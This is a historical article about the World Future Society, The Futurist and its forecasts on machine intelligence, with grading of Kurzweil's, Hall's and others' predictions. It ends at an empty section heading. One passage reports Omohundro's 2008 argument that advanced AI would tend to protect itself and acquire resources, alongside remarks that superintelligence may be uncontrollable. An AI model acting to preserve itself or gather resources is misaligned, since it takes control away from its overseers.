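# The World Future Society and machine intelligence: its influence and its forecasting record

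## What the World Future Society was

The World Future Society was for decades the largest membership organisation for people interested in the future. The journalist Edward Cornish founded it in Washington in 1966. Anyone could join by paying dues, which included a subscription to the society's magazine, *The Futurist*. From 1967 to 2015 the magazine printed articles and forecasts on subjects including technology, business, education, the environment and artificial intelligence (AI).

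The society served both futures studies and popular futurism. Futures studies is the organised study of possible, probable and preferable futures, practised in universities, think tanks and consultancies. Popular futurism is writing and speaking about the future for a general audience, and the society's magazine belonged mostly to this category. The society grew up with a wider American movement of the 1960s and 1970s. Tolon (2011), in *The American futures studies movement (1965-1975)*, describes people with very different motives using the study of possible futures to express their desires, fears and visions; Cornish was motivated by fear.

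### Founding

Cornish had studied social psychology at Harvard and spent six years as a wire-service correspondent for United Press before he took a quieter job writing for the National Geographic Society in Washington. In *The Search for Foresight*, a memoir that ran in *The Futurist*, Cornish (2007) recalls that his office window looked out on the Soviet embassy. During the crises of 1961 and 1962 he assumed that at least one Soviet nuclear missile was pointing at the city, and he thought for months about moving his family to Australia, but his wife would not go. His anxiety subsided after the Cuban missile crisis, but it left him preoccupied with whether there was any way to tell what might happen.

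Cornish got help from a childhood friend, John Dixon, whose job at Xerox was to show off the company's copiers by sending scholars photocopies of papers that would interest them. Through Dixon, he learned of the French economist Bertrand de Jouvenel and of researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US military. De Jouvenel's book *The Art of Conjecture* persuaded Cornish that people could glimpse some future possibilities, even if they could never know everything. He wanted to start a magazine about the future, but a Ford Foundation representative told him there was little point in applying for money. He also looked for an existing association to join. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke had dedicated a book to his colleagues in an "Institute of Twenty-first Century Studies", but when Cornish wrote to ask about it, Clarke replied that the institute was imaginary.

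In 1966 Cornish produced a newsletter himself and took its title from "The Futurists", an essay *Time* magazine had just published. He could think of only 40 or 50 people to send it to, so he added corporate planners and government officials whose names he found in directories. He also enclosed spare copies for readers to pass on. Scores of people wrote back, including Clarke, his fellow writer Isaac Asimov, the designer Buckminster Fuller and Glenn Seaborg, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission.

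A steering committee began meeting at the National Science Foundation that August and announced the new society on 28 October 1966, at a lunch for about two dozen guests in a Washington restaurant. AAI Foresight's obituary, *Edward S. Cornish (1927-2019)*, dates the founding to 18 October, but according to Cornish, that was the day of an earlier meeting where outsiders commented on the plan. His date of 28 October is probably right, since he worked from minutes kept by the society's first treasurer.

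The committee argued over who should be allowed to join. Charles Williams, who worked at the National Science Foundation, wanted a professional body with qualifications for membership. Cornish pointed out that requiring a doctorate would exclude both Williams and himself, and that requiring any degree would exclude Fuller. They settled on open membership, with special services for people who had a professional or scientific interest. The social psychologist David Goldberg objected to the singular "future" in the name because he thought people had many alternative futures to choose among. The society kept the name but added the subtitle "An Association for the Study of Alternative Futures" to meet his objection.

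### Publications, methods and meetings

The first regular issue of *The Futurist*, dated February 1967, was a 16-page newsletter that Cornish had assembled from news releases, speeches, magazine articles and whatever else he could find. One article, under the byline of Vice President Hubert Humphrey, predicted a permanent base on the moon and control of the weather. In another, the oceanographer Athelstan Spilhaus expected most ships of the future to be submarines. By the end of 1968 the newsletter had a glossy cover and Cornish was calling it a magazine. *1999 The World of Tomorrow*, an anthology he edited from its pages, carries the magazine's later subtitle, "A Journal of Forecasts, Trends, and Ideas about the Future".

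The magazine's contributors included many people who were not professional futurists. A University of Michigan Library note on the magazine lists Margaret Mead, Al Gore, Newt Gingrich and B. F. Skinner, along with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The political scientist Jim Dator recalled in AAI Foresight's obituary of Cornish that, for a while, it was the only magazine about the future that most Americans were likely to come across on newsstands and in public libraries.

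Specialists could pay extra for a supplemental programme that sent them scholarly papers, which Williams's family and neighbours collated by hand around a ping-pong table. The society also published the *World Future Society Bulletin*, which it later replaced with a journal, *Futures Research Quarterly*. In 1979 it took on *Future Survey*, which summarised new writing in the field. A later journal for professional members was called *World Future Review*. The society also sold books by post and published some, including volumes of conference papers. It was the North American publisher of *The Information Society as Post-Industrial Society*, in which the Japanese writer Yoneji Masuda imagined a utopia based on computers.

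Contributors to these publications used a few standard methods. Trend extrapolation assumes that something measurable, such as population or the speed of computers, will keep changing as it has in the past. A scenario describes how events could unfold from a stated starting point. Herman Kahn developed the technique at RAND while studying nuclear war. The Delphi method polls experts repeatedly. They answer separately, see how the group answered, and can then revise their answers. Other contributors gave their opinions without using a formal method. Many futurists also distinguish a forecast, a statement of likelihood, from a prediction, a flat claim that something will happen, but Cornish used the two words interchangeably.

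The society's conferences brought it public attention. Cornish had feared that the first, in Washington in 1971, would bankrupt the society, but 1,016 people registered, and *The Washington Post* covered the event on its front page. About 2,000 people came in 1975, when the speakers included Senator Edward Kennedy, the sociologist Daniel Bell and Alvin Toffler, whose best-seller *Future Shock* had done much to raise futurists' standing. *1975* (2009), a reporter's account of that meeting, calls it "the big tent of futurism".

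The society's largest gathering was in Toronto in July 1980, which it organised with its Canadian counterpart. *First Global Conference on the Future*, a report on the proceedings, puts registration at about 5,000, far more than the organisers had expected. Most registrants were North American, but several hundred travelled from Europe, and some came from the Soviet Union and China. The opening session set a group of optimists led by Kahn against people who were worried about population and resources, including Lester Brown of the Worldwatch Institute. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why have the futurists gone upbeat?* (1980), most attendees seemed to be looking forward to the future, whereas such a gathering would have been frightening seven or eight years earlier.

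Between conferences, members met in local chapters. The earliest were in Los Angeles and in Minneapolis–St. Paul, where the organiser was Earl Joseph, a computer scientist at Sperry Rand. Stockholm followed in 1970 and London in 1971. By 1974 Cornish counted 20 chapters, plus committees or coordinators in 36 other places. Some early participants in Stockholm objected to belonging to a US-based organisation and, to Cornish's dismay, held it responsible for the Vietnam War.

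The World Futures Studies Federation, a separate organization with a similar name, began in Paris in 1973 as a network of leading futurists. The federation calls the society its "larger US cousin" and traces its own origins to people who wanted more cultural pluralism in the field.

### The neutral clearinghouse

From the start, the society had a rule against taking sides. In its statement of objectives, it promised to make people more aware of the future "without advocating particular ideologies or engaging in political activities". As early as 1967, Henry David, who chaired the society's advisory council, argued that it ought to propose desirable futures. Cornish disagreed. He thought that plenty of groups already promoted causes, and that people lacked a neutral clearinghouse for forecasts, where those who disagreed could learn from one another. He also hoped, though he mostly kept this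 to himself, that a neutral forum on the future might help the cause of peace. He was delighted when a Soviet official came to the 1971 conference.

The magazine followed the same policy. The University of Michigan Library describes *The Futurist* as taking no stand on what the future would or should be like. Lane Jennings, who joined the staff about ten years after the founding, wrote in a companion piece to Cornish's memoir that the society welcomed every point of view, including the "just plain wacky", or at least did not reject any unread.

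This makes "the society's record" hard to define. Humphrey's forecast of a moon base came from a speech he had given elsewhere, and the society did not endorse the forecast by printing it. The same is true of an article on thinking machines by a computer scientist or a science-fiction writer. A hit rate for a few hundred forecasts from the magazine, meaning the share that a grader judges to have come true, would reflect both the people who made the forecasts and the taste of the editors who picked them. Cornish tried to work out a hit rate for the first issue thirty years later. Such a rate is a poor guide to futurists in general, since many of them never wrote for the magazine and the politicians and executives who did were often not futurists.

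The society's neutrality is only a partial defence, because its editors still decided what to publish. Cornish admitted that some early issues could be called "future porn", meaning glowing descriptions of a glamorous future, and he attributed this to the prosperous mood of the 1960s. In June 1967 he had warned in the magazine that writers on the future were focusing on how today's problems would be solved and neglecting the problems that today's actions would cause. Such editorial remarks are about the closest the society came to stating its own views. Its choices for covers, anthologies and conference programmes are weaker evidence of those views, because they show what the staff thought deserved readers' attention, which was not necessarily what they believed.

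### How large it was

Cornish reports that the society had three members on 1 December 1966, 340 the following March and 1,500 by the end of its first year. The obituary by AAI Foresight gives about 3,000 by 1967, double his figure. Membership reached 4,000 in 1970 and 15,000 at the start of 1974. For the first six years, the headquarters was the back porch of Cornish's house in Bethesda, Maryland, until his wife insisted that it move out.

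The membership figures are less reliable after 1974. The society's publicity later claimed about 25,000 members in more than 80 countries. In *Asleep at the wheel*, the futures scholar Richard Slaughter (2008) tried to check this with the society, which would give him only a dated publicity sheet. He turned instead to the registered circulation of *The Futurist*, which was 17,500 in 2006. Slaughter thought this number was an underestimate but didn't explain why. It seems more likely to be an upper limit on membership, since members received the magazine automatically and copies also went to libraries and newsstands.

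Membership could have been higher earlier. William Halal, a futurist who knew Cornish, remembered about 30,000 members and conferences of as many as 8,000 people, but he gave no year for either number. The conference figure is hard to reconcile with the Toronto meeting, which drew about 5,000 people and which Dator, citing a colleague, described as the largest group of futurists ever under one roof. Halal's membership figure may also be too high. The largest count with a firm date is Cornish's 15,000. A peak of between 20,000 and 30,000 members, in the late 1970s or the 1980s, is plausible but unproven.

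### Decline

Cornish stepped down as president in 2004, after 38 years, and continued to edit the magazine through 2010. Timothy Mack, a lawyer who had first worked for the society on its 1971 conference, ran it until 2014. Amy Zalman, a national security specialist, succeeded him. According to SOIF's biographical note *Amy Zalman*, she was to maintain the society's original mission as a neutral clearinghouse while making the organisation more relevant.

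The society had always been short of money. Foundations and philanthropists gave Cornish almost nothing, so he repeatedly raised the dues, which put off young people and people in poor countries. Advertisers stayed away too, because futurists as a group were not big buyers of any particular kind of product. The print magazine ended in 2015. By the following summer, the society had what Rosenstein (2016), a speaker at its fiftieth-anniversary conference, called "completely new leadership", under Julie Friedman Steele, a 3D-printing executive. It had also moved from Bethesda to Chicago and planned to turn *The Futurist* into a website of articles gathered from elsewhere and posts by members.

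About 530 people attended the anniversary conference in Washington that July. A staff member told AAI Foresight that the society had "almost 3,000" members, a fifth of the number Cornish had counted in 1974. A board member said the society had suspended the magazine for financial reasons. A private online network was to replace it as the main benefit of membership, and many attendees worried that they would have nothing to hand to prospective members. Soon afterwards the society began raising money for several projects, including reviving the magazine. *World Future Review* had already separated from the society, with Dator as editor and the academic press SAGE as publisher.

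The new leadership also loosened the old rule. The society's undated entry in the nonprofit directory Idealist, *World Future Society*, lists "advocating" among its objectives, to make the public aware of the world's major challenges, and offers to "ignite the futurist in everyone". This is closer to what Henry David wanted in 1967 than to what Cornish built. Cornish died in August 2019. It is unclear whether the society is still active in 2026.

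## What The Futurist printed about machine intelligence

### Computers and robots before 2000

Most of the articles on AI in *The Futurist* that are easy to find today come from the magazine's last decade. For the years before 2000, only excerpts from two 1986 articles and the title of a book are readily available, which is too little to show how often or how well the magazine covered the subject.

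One of the 1986 articles was about personal robots. *The Future of Personal Robots (1986)* (Gizmodo, 2007) reproduces a passage in which the writer admits that existing robots could amuse small children but offered older people little beyond the challenge of programming them. Future robots would be "complete home-entertainment centers" that could sing, dance, tell jokes and run the television, stereo and telephone. The Gizmodo piece called mass production of such robots unlikely any time soon, and a mechanical person one of the least useful forms a robot could take. Since Amazon released the Echo in 2014, millions of households have bought a loudspeaker that tells jokes, plays music and operates the television, but cannot dance.

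The other article, by the consultants Edith Weiner and Arnold Brown, listed issues for the 1990s. Gizmodo's *Questions for the 90s* (2014) recounts that they expected robots and computers to displace workers, and said society would have to decide what to do with "the wealth these machines create". One idea was to tax companies for the robots they used. They also worried that children would learn to communicate with computers before they had a proper grasp of English. US unemployment ended the 1990s at about 4%. Robot taxes did not become a major issue in that decade, but the idea returned in 2017, when Bill Gates endorsed it.

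The society also published a book on the subject, Cornish's *The Computerized society: Living and working in an electronic age* (1985). Its staff used the word "intelligence" loosely in this period. In an article on Commodore.ca, the magazine's architecture editor, Roy Mason, says that "each room can have intelligence" in Xanadu, a house with what people would now call home automation. Its kitchen had four microcomputers that would plan supper around whatever nutrients a person had missed at lunch.

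### Earl Joseph's cookie machine

Earl Joseph, a computer scientist at Sperry, organised the society's members in Minnesota. He was discussing the digital revolution long before it happened, according to MPR News' *Group dreams of guessing the future* (2011). The Rake's *Destination*, a magazine article published around the time of a society conference in Minneapolis, says the society was wary of local groups until Joseph overwhelmed it with his enthusiasm.

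A 1978 recording of *Spectrum*, a Minnesota public radio programme, makes it possible to check Joseph's forecasts. He was speaking to the St. Paul Rotary Club, so neither the society nor its magazine published them. He began by saying that a computer not much bigger than a quarter now had 20 times the power of the room-sized machines of the 1940s and cost less than $5. He expected the next ten years to bring as much improvement as the previous thirty.

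He then described cars in which radar sensors would scan the road, other sensors would monitor the brakes and the driver's reaction time, and a cheap computer would calculate the time to impact. If the driver could not react fast enough, the computer would take over. He said there would be no more highway accidents by 1985. About 44,000 people died on American roads that year, and the toll was still around 40,000 a year in the 2020s. Automatic emergency braking works much as Joseph described, but it became common on new cars only in the 2010s and prevents only some crashes.

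His predictions about farm machines have fared worse. One machine would loosen the soil with sound or microwaves and plant capsules containing seed, fertiliser and pesticide, replacing about a dozen passes over the field with one. Another would be a miniature factory on wheels that harvested wheat and turned it into packaged cookies on the spot. The farmer would plant some sugar beet and flavouring alongside the wheat for the recipe. Joseph expected such machines to be in common use in 10 to 20 years, but no such industry exists. He reasoned that each journey from farm to mill to bakery to shop wasted energy, but he did not consider whether a large bakery might make cookies more cheaply than thousands of small mobile ones.

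Joseph did better with what he called "people appliances". He described a flat-screen book that its owner could write on, glasses that projected three-dimensional images, and a wrist device that monitored the pulse and warned of heart trouble. He also described "knowledge-based systems" that would hold almost everything society knew and tell people how to use it, which is roughly what people now want from a search engine or a chatbot. He was often right about what people would want computers to do, but his dates were decades too early. He expected knowledge-based systems to transform business between 1985 and 1990, when the companies that sold "expert systems" mostly disappointed their customers.

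He joked about a cookie machine that refuses to work because it has a headache. He said the one thing he could forecast "with 100% accuracy" was that some designer would build such silliness into a machine, and this forecast also proved correct.

### Kurzweil's argument in 2006

Among the articles now easy to find, the magazine's most substantial treatment of AI was a feature in the March–April 2006 issue. Tucker, the magazine's assistant editor, introduced it in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*. He called the prospect "both startling and optimistic" and said people should repeatedly and earnestly ask the philosophical questions it raised. In keeping with the society's neutrality, he presented one long article and several invited replies without choosing between them.

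*The future of machine + human intelligence* (2006), a long article by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, drew on his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He used "the Singularity" to mean a future period when technological change becomes so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human life.

His argument starts from exponential growth. He wrote that most people expect change to continue at its present speed, but that the speed is doubling every decade. Measured at the pace of the year 2000, the whole twentieth century had produced about 20 years of progress. The next 20 years' worth would take until 2014, and another 20 would take only seven years more. The twenty-first century would produce about 20,000 years of progress. That total is right if each decade is counted at its final speed, which gives 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second and so on, adding up to 20,460.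 A smooth curve with the same doubling time gives closer to 15,000. The difference hardly matters, because nobody has a unit for measuring technological progress in general, and the doubling is an assumption.

Kurzweil next predicted three overlapping revolutions. The first, in genetics, would have its full effect on society by 2020. The second, in nanotechnology, would follow about a decade later. He expected it to produce molecular assemblers, machines that could build almost any product by putting molecules together. The third and most important was "strong AI", his term for computer thinking that exceeds human thinking.

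He dated the third revolution by comparing the capacity of brains and machines. He put one human brain at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second and all human brains together at 10<sup>26</sup>, which rounds the world's population up to ten billion. He expected human capacity to stay nearly constant because it is biological, while machine capacity grew exponentially and was far ahead by the mid-2040s.

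Kurzweil's argument depended on nanotechnology to provide the software. Microscopic robots, or nanobots, would scan human brains in enough detail for engineers to learn how they work and reproduce their methods in software. Kurzweil considered whether AI might come first and design the nanotechnology, but concluded that the main breakthroughs in nanotechnology would come slightly earlier, "around 2025 for nanotechnology and 2029 for strong AI". He also expected nanobots to be connecting living brains to computers by about 2030. Elsewhere in the article he wrote that AI would only begin to "upstage" human intelligence at the end of the 2030s, which seems inconsistent with his 2029 date for strong AI.

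He gave other reasons why machines would overtake people. They can pass knowledge to one another directly, while people have to use language, which is slower. They can find patterns in financial and scientific data that human brains did not evolve to see. As human knowledge moved onto the Web, machines would also get better at reading and combining it.

Kurzweil also briefly raised the problem of control. People could at least try to manage nanotechnology, he wrote, but "superintelligence by its nature cannot be controlled". He then turned to the definition of "human". He called for much more investment in defences against the dangers of technology, but the defences he dated, to the late 2010s, were against nanotechnology. He favoured restrictions on publishing a flu virus's genome and on building self-replicating devices, but proposed nothing similar for AI.

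The article suggests why Kurzweil was not more worried. He thought machine intelligence should still count as human, because it would come out of human civilisation and at least partly copy the brain. People would then merge with it. On that view there would be no separate party to control, but the argument depends on AI developing in this way.

### The replies

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher, saw this weakness. His reply, *Runaway Artificial Intelligence?* (2006), accepted most of Kurzweil's forecasts but called him too conservative about AI, which Hall expected well before anyone could scan a brain neuron by neuron. Hall wrote that the necessary hardware already existed by most estimates, though it was expensive. He said existing methods could produce programs expert in any well-defined field, and the breakthroughs that would let such programs learn for themselves "could happen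 easily in the next decade".

If AI did not come from copying brains, it would not inherit human values from them. Hall agreed that the brain-based route would be "the wise and prudent course", but he feared there was a shortcut without that safeguard. His example was a corporation. Companies already relied on software whose algorithms no manager understood, and it was a short step to a system that made more profitable decisions than the managers did. A similar worry motivates AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers and users intend. The worry is that a system can be very good at reaching a goal that leaves out most of what people care about. Hall did not propose a solution.

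The other replies had less to do with AI. John Smart, who ran a foundation for the study of accelerating change, thought Kurzweil was too hopeful about biotechnology because biology was frail, slow and complex. He expected that by the time people could improve their bodies much, they would prefer technological environments. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, thought machines might rival the human mind after about thirty years of progress in computing. He worried that cheap nanofactories would leave young men well fed but without purpose, and inclined to form gangs.

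Richard Eckersley, who studied well-being at the Australian National University, asked why anyone should want the future Kurzweil described. In his surveys, only a fifth to a quarter of young people believed in technical fixes like Kurzweil's, and about three-quarters thought that science and technology were alienating people from each other and from nature. He argued that health and happiness come from relationships and meaning, and that Kurzweil's future had almost nothing to do with either. Kurzweil answered that life before modern medicine had been short and miserable, and that telephones and the internet bring people together. He addressed Eckersley's rosy view of the past but not the harder part of his question, which was who had decided that humanity should pursue the Singularity.

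The feature also had a profile of Kurzweil by his doctor, Terry Grossman, who reported that Kurzweil took more than 200 supplement pills a day and had a biological age almost two decades below his real one. Grossman was not an independent source, as the two had written a book together about living long enough to live forever.

### Later articles on AGI and copied brains

Tucker returned to the subject in the March–April 2008 issue with an article on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do the full range of intellectual work that people do. In its press release, *FUTURIST Magazine Reveals Tomorrow's AI Revolution* (2008), the society promised "tremendous wealth" to whoever developed it. Tucker was more cautious. He expected cheaper and faster processors to make narrow AI systems more effective and more common, but doubted that this trend alone would produce the intellectual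 breakthrough AGI needed. He thought many of the problems about meaning that scientists had faced decades earlier were as real as ever.

He had interviewed Peter Norvig, Google's research director; Rodney Brooks, the head of robotics at MIT; Barney Pell, who ran the search company Powerset; and Steve Omohundro, the founder of Self-Aware Systems, among others. The press release quotes only Tucker, so it doesn't show how they disagreed. Omohundro is the most interesting of them for the history of AI safety. In a paper on "AI drives", also from 2008, he argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers prevented it. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) analysed that paper as one of five famous AI predictions.

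Tucker also observed, more hopefully, that people were moving their knowledge onto the Web in blogs, reports, news and academic papers, while building systems to sort and analyse it. This might hasten the day when AI could do any labour-intensive task, or even communicate, govern and make art better than people.

In the January–February 2014 issue, near the end of the magazine's run, the economist Robin Hanson described an economy run by computer copies of human brains, which companies would make from scans and employ as virtual workers. In *Me in The Futurist*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he told readers that the article broke no new ground but might be more accessible than his other work. He also wondered whether the film references the editor had added really helped.

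### How the claims have aged

The dated forecasts in the 2006 feature can now be graded one at a time. The table shows how they stood in December 2026.

| Forecaster and claim | Due | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil: a drug-releasing implant from the company MicroCHIPS could be on sale, if trials went smoothly | 2008 | Wrong. The company's first human trial results came out in 2012. |
| Kurzweil: 20 more years' worth of progress | 2014 | Impossible to grade without a unit of progress. |
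| Hall: breakthroughs that let programs learn for themselves | 2016 | Right, on the most natural reading. |
| Kurzweil: the full effects of the genetic revolution | 2020 | Wrong. Gene editing and mRNA vaccines are important, but medicine is nowhere near eliminating disease. |
| Kurzweil: the main breakthroughs in molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 | Wrong. Nobody has built a general-purpose molecular assembler. |
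| Broderick: affordable computers a million times better | 2026 | Wrong. Even the fastest supercomputer of late 2025 was only about 6,500 times faster than that of 2006. |
| Hall: AI before nanotechnology can scan brains at the level of neurons | 2020s | Right so far. |
| Kurzweil: virtual reality that engages all the senses | 2020s | Not quite due, but very unlikely. Headsets mainly provide sight and sound. |
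| Kurzweil: strong AI | 2029 | Open. |
| Kurzweil: nanobots that link brains to computers | About 2030 | Not yet due, but very unlikely. |
| Kurzweil: machine intelligence far ahead of biological intelligence | Mid-2040s | Not yet due. |

Kurzweil's largest error was the order of events. He expected nanotechnology to come first and provide the brain scans that AI would need. Instead, AI systems that converse, write software and do research-level mathematics arrived while molecular assemblers still existed only as designs. Brain scanning is also far behind. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. The leading AI systems are not copies of any brain, so both Kurzweil's route and the one in Hanson's article have so far proved unnecessary.

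Hall's ten-year timeframe fits the rise of deep learning very well. Deep learning trains large artificial neural networks on examples, so programmers do not have to write the rules. In 2012 a network trained on over a million labelled photographs won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. In March 2016, ten years after Hall's reply appeared, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. It had learned from human games and then from playing against itself. A strict grader could object that Hall said only that the breakthroughs "could" happen, and that an IBM program had taught itself backgammon by 1992. If Hall meant that human-level AI would arrive by 2016, he was wrong.

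He was too optimistic about hardware, at least by Kurzweil's estimate that the brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer in 2006 performed about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and no machine passed 10<sup>16</sup> until 2011. Lower estimates of the brain's capacity would make his claim correct, but he did not say which estimate he had in mind.

Hall's fear of a shortcut without human values is harder to grade because it has no date. The shortcut exists, but Hall did not foresee that language models would learn a good deal about human values from the vast amounts of human writing they are trained on. A model can learn what people value without acting on it, so developers still have to train their models to behave well, using methods that do not always work. Hall's brief warning has held up better than Kurzweil's account of how AI would come to share human values.

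Tucker's doubt about cheap computing was half right. The advance took better training methods and a great deal of data as well as faster processors, but computing mattered more than he suggested. The network that won the 2012 contest ran on two graphics cards of the kind sold to video-game players, and later models improved greatly as companies spent more on computing. His remark about the Web held up better, since the text people had put there became the main training material for language models. Kurzweil had made a similar point in a single sentence, but neither presented it as the likely route to AGI.

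The remaining prediction is Kurzweil's date of 2029 for strong AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to what Kurzweil meant by strong AI, and more than a year ahead of his date. The estimate makes 2029 a serious possibility but doesn't settle the matter, because the group expects rapid progress more confidently than many other forecasters do and had recently shortened its timelines sharply. If the date proves right, Kurzweil will deserve credit for trusting the growth of computing power, but much less for his account of how AI would be built.

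## How the forecasts scored

### The magazine's 68%

*The Futurist*'s editor, Cornish, seems to be the only person who has graded a batch of the magazine's own forecasts. In January 1997 he reviewed 34 forecasts from the first issue, published in 1967, and judged 23 right and 11 wrong, a hit rate of 68%. *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), an article by the futurist Andy Hines in the society's *World Future Review*, gives these totals but doesn't list the forecasts or say who made them.

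If Cornish included the first issue's forecasts of a moon base, weather control and submarine merchant ships, they should be among the 11 misses. Hines doesn't mention any forecast about thinking machines, so the score is not evidence of how well the magazine covered AI.

The sample of 34 forecasts is also small. Even if it fairly represented what the magazine printed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 51% to 81%. The real uncertainty is larger, because the calculation assumes that each forecast succeeds or fails independently. Several forecasts about space travel, for example, could all fail because governments stopped paying for it.

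Cornish graded only one issue of the magazine, and its authors included a vice president and an oceanographer. The theologian Leonard Sweet soon exaggerated the score in his book *SoulTsunami*, describing it as the record of "the best futurists in the country" over 30 years of the magazine.

Sweet also described a better test, in which *The Economist* asked company heads, finance ministers and London garbage collectors in 1984 to forecast the next ten years of the economy. By 1994 the garbage collectors had done as well as the company heads, and both had beaten the finance ministers. All the groups answered the same questions, so each group's score was a baseline for the others. Cornish's score has no baseline, so 68% could reflect skilled forecasters or easy forecasts. A study by Mullins for the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology used uninformed guesses as a baseline for more than 400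 long-range forecasts.

A hit rate also counts safe and daring forecasts equally, and doesn't reflect how sure the forecaster was. The Brier score takes confidence into account by averaging the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who had given each of Cornish's 34 forecasts a 70% chance would have scored 0.22, while someone certain of all of them would have scored 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. Both would have a hit rate of 68%.

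Finally, Cornish was grading forecasts from a magazine he had founded and still edited. He may have been scrupulous, but the result would be much more convincing if someone who did not know him had also graded them.

### Forecasts for 2025

Hines cited Cornish's score because it was "amazingly close" to one of his own. In the 1990s he had worked with Joseph Coates and John Mahaffie at the consultancy Coates & Jarratt on a book of forecasts for 2025. Eighteen large organisations sponsored the project and insisted on the team's best guesses. The book listed 83 "highly probable" assumptions about 2025 and 24 slightly less probable ones. The society published only Hines's review of the consultancy's forecasts.

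Hines found 66% of the 107 forecasts "on track". This measure differs from Cornish's because in 2009 the forecasts still had 16 years to run. Another 22% needed "a boost", meaning they were off course but still plausible, 8% were coming soon, and only four forecasts, or 4%, had already happened. The scale had no grade for a forecast that was simply wrong. The match with Cornish's 68% is therefore close to a coincidence, though Hines conceded that "two data points don't make a case".

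Some of Hines's "on track" grades were generous, including three for forecasts that failed. The book predicted that energy use per person in advanced nations would fall to 66% of its 1990 level. Hines wrote that "if present trends continue, this will not happen by 2025", but he marked it on track because he expected rising prices and a growing sense of limits to change the trend. The other two forecasts were a global currency and the harvesting of Antarctic icebergs to water dry regions.

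Hines recognised that he might be biased and asked other members of the Association of Professional Futurists to grade the list. More than a dozen did, and their average score was 3.42 out of 5, compared with his 4.05. They gave lower scores than he did in every category except automation and information technology.

These averages are hard to interpret. On the printed scale, "already happening" scores 1 point and "needs a boost" scores 3, apparently because Hines counted early arrival as a timing error. A forecast that had already come true therefore lowered the average. His numbers are also inconsistent. One category had only two forecasts, and he marked one of them "needs a boost". Its average could not be higher than 4, but his table gives 4.50.

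In a later blog post, *More on technological forecasting accuracy*, Hines used more flattering labels. He called 66% of the forecasts correct, 22% "essentially correct" and 12% partly correct or wrong. The 22% matches the share of forecasts earlier labelled off course. The 12% matches the share that had already happened or soon would, so he seems to have counted his four clearest successes as partly correct or wrong.

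The book's two main forecasts about AI can be graded properly now that 2025 has passed. Number 31, on the "highly probable" list, was that expert systems would develop until machine learning would "mimic or surpass human learning", and that a toaster would learn how dark each person liked their bread. In 2009, Hines thought machine learning was on track to mimic human learning but not to surpass it.

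The forecast's central claim was right, because it required only mimicry. By 2025 machines could learn languages, games and programming from examples, and they had surpassed people at some of these, though they usually needed far more examples than a person does. The details were wrong. The progress came from deep learning rather than expert systems, which mostly follow rules that people write for them. Toasters also still have a dial. If every clause had to hold, the whole forecast would count as wrong.

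In number 97, Coates, Mahaffie and Hines predicted that AI would "flower" as an aid to professionals and ordinary workers, and as a way to do routine tasks, check software and teach. They were right. By 2025 programmers were using AI to write and test code, and students were using it to study. In Georgia Tech's review of forecasts for that year, the business professor Alex Hsu said that companies outside the technology industry were using AI models to improve their margins. The forecast set no threshold for "flower", but AI had passed any reasonable one. This was the clearer of their two successes, although it was the one they had put on their less probable list.

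Forecasts of scores on particular tests need much less interpretation than forecasts that use words like "mimic". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared survey forecasts of such scores with the actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. However, the survey looked only about a year ahead, which is much easier than forecasting 2025 from the 1990s.

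### Why computing forecasts did better

Richard Albright studied old forecasts more carefully in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). He took 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely by the end of the century in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, which came from Kahn's think tank, the Hudson Institute, not from the society. Eight experts graded each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?", and Albright averaged their grades. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived on time. The rate was about 80% in computers and communications, and no higher than about 50% in any other field. The panel gave some of its highest grades to cheap worldwide communication and the pervasive use of computers in business, and some of its lowest to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

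Albright thought forecasts about computing and communications were more accurate because both were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Fye and colleagues (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than those about other technologies, but their data did not show why.

These results do not show that forecasts about machine intelligence are equally good. Anyone can plot the price of computing over time, but nobody in 1967 had a comparable graph of intelligence. Armstrong and colleagues looked at predictions of when human-level AI would arrive and found that the dates varied widely, with no sign of convergence and no visible difference between experts and amateurs. Earl Joseph was not unusual in giving dates that were decades too early.

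Albright's study bothered Hines, so he graded the same 100 forecasts himself, more strictly than usual. He reported that 49% had clearly occurred by 2000 and another 25% were close. These figures are probably a better guide than his 66%, because the deadline had passed and the forecasts were not his own.

Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, put Albright's overall figure at about 45%. He thought it was hard to tell whether that was good, since nobody had polled other experts in 1967 to find out how obvious the forecasts seemed. He was more confident that Kahn and Wiener had been too sure of themselves. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would bet at even odds, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range is 5 to 1 in favor, or 83%,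 so Muehlhauser inferred that they must have thought each item on the main list more than 83% likely. The inference is reasonable, although Kahn and Wiener also said that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

### One futurist, many grades

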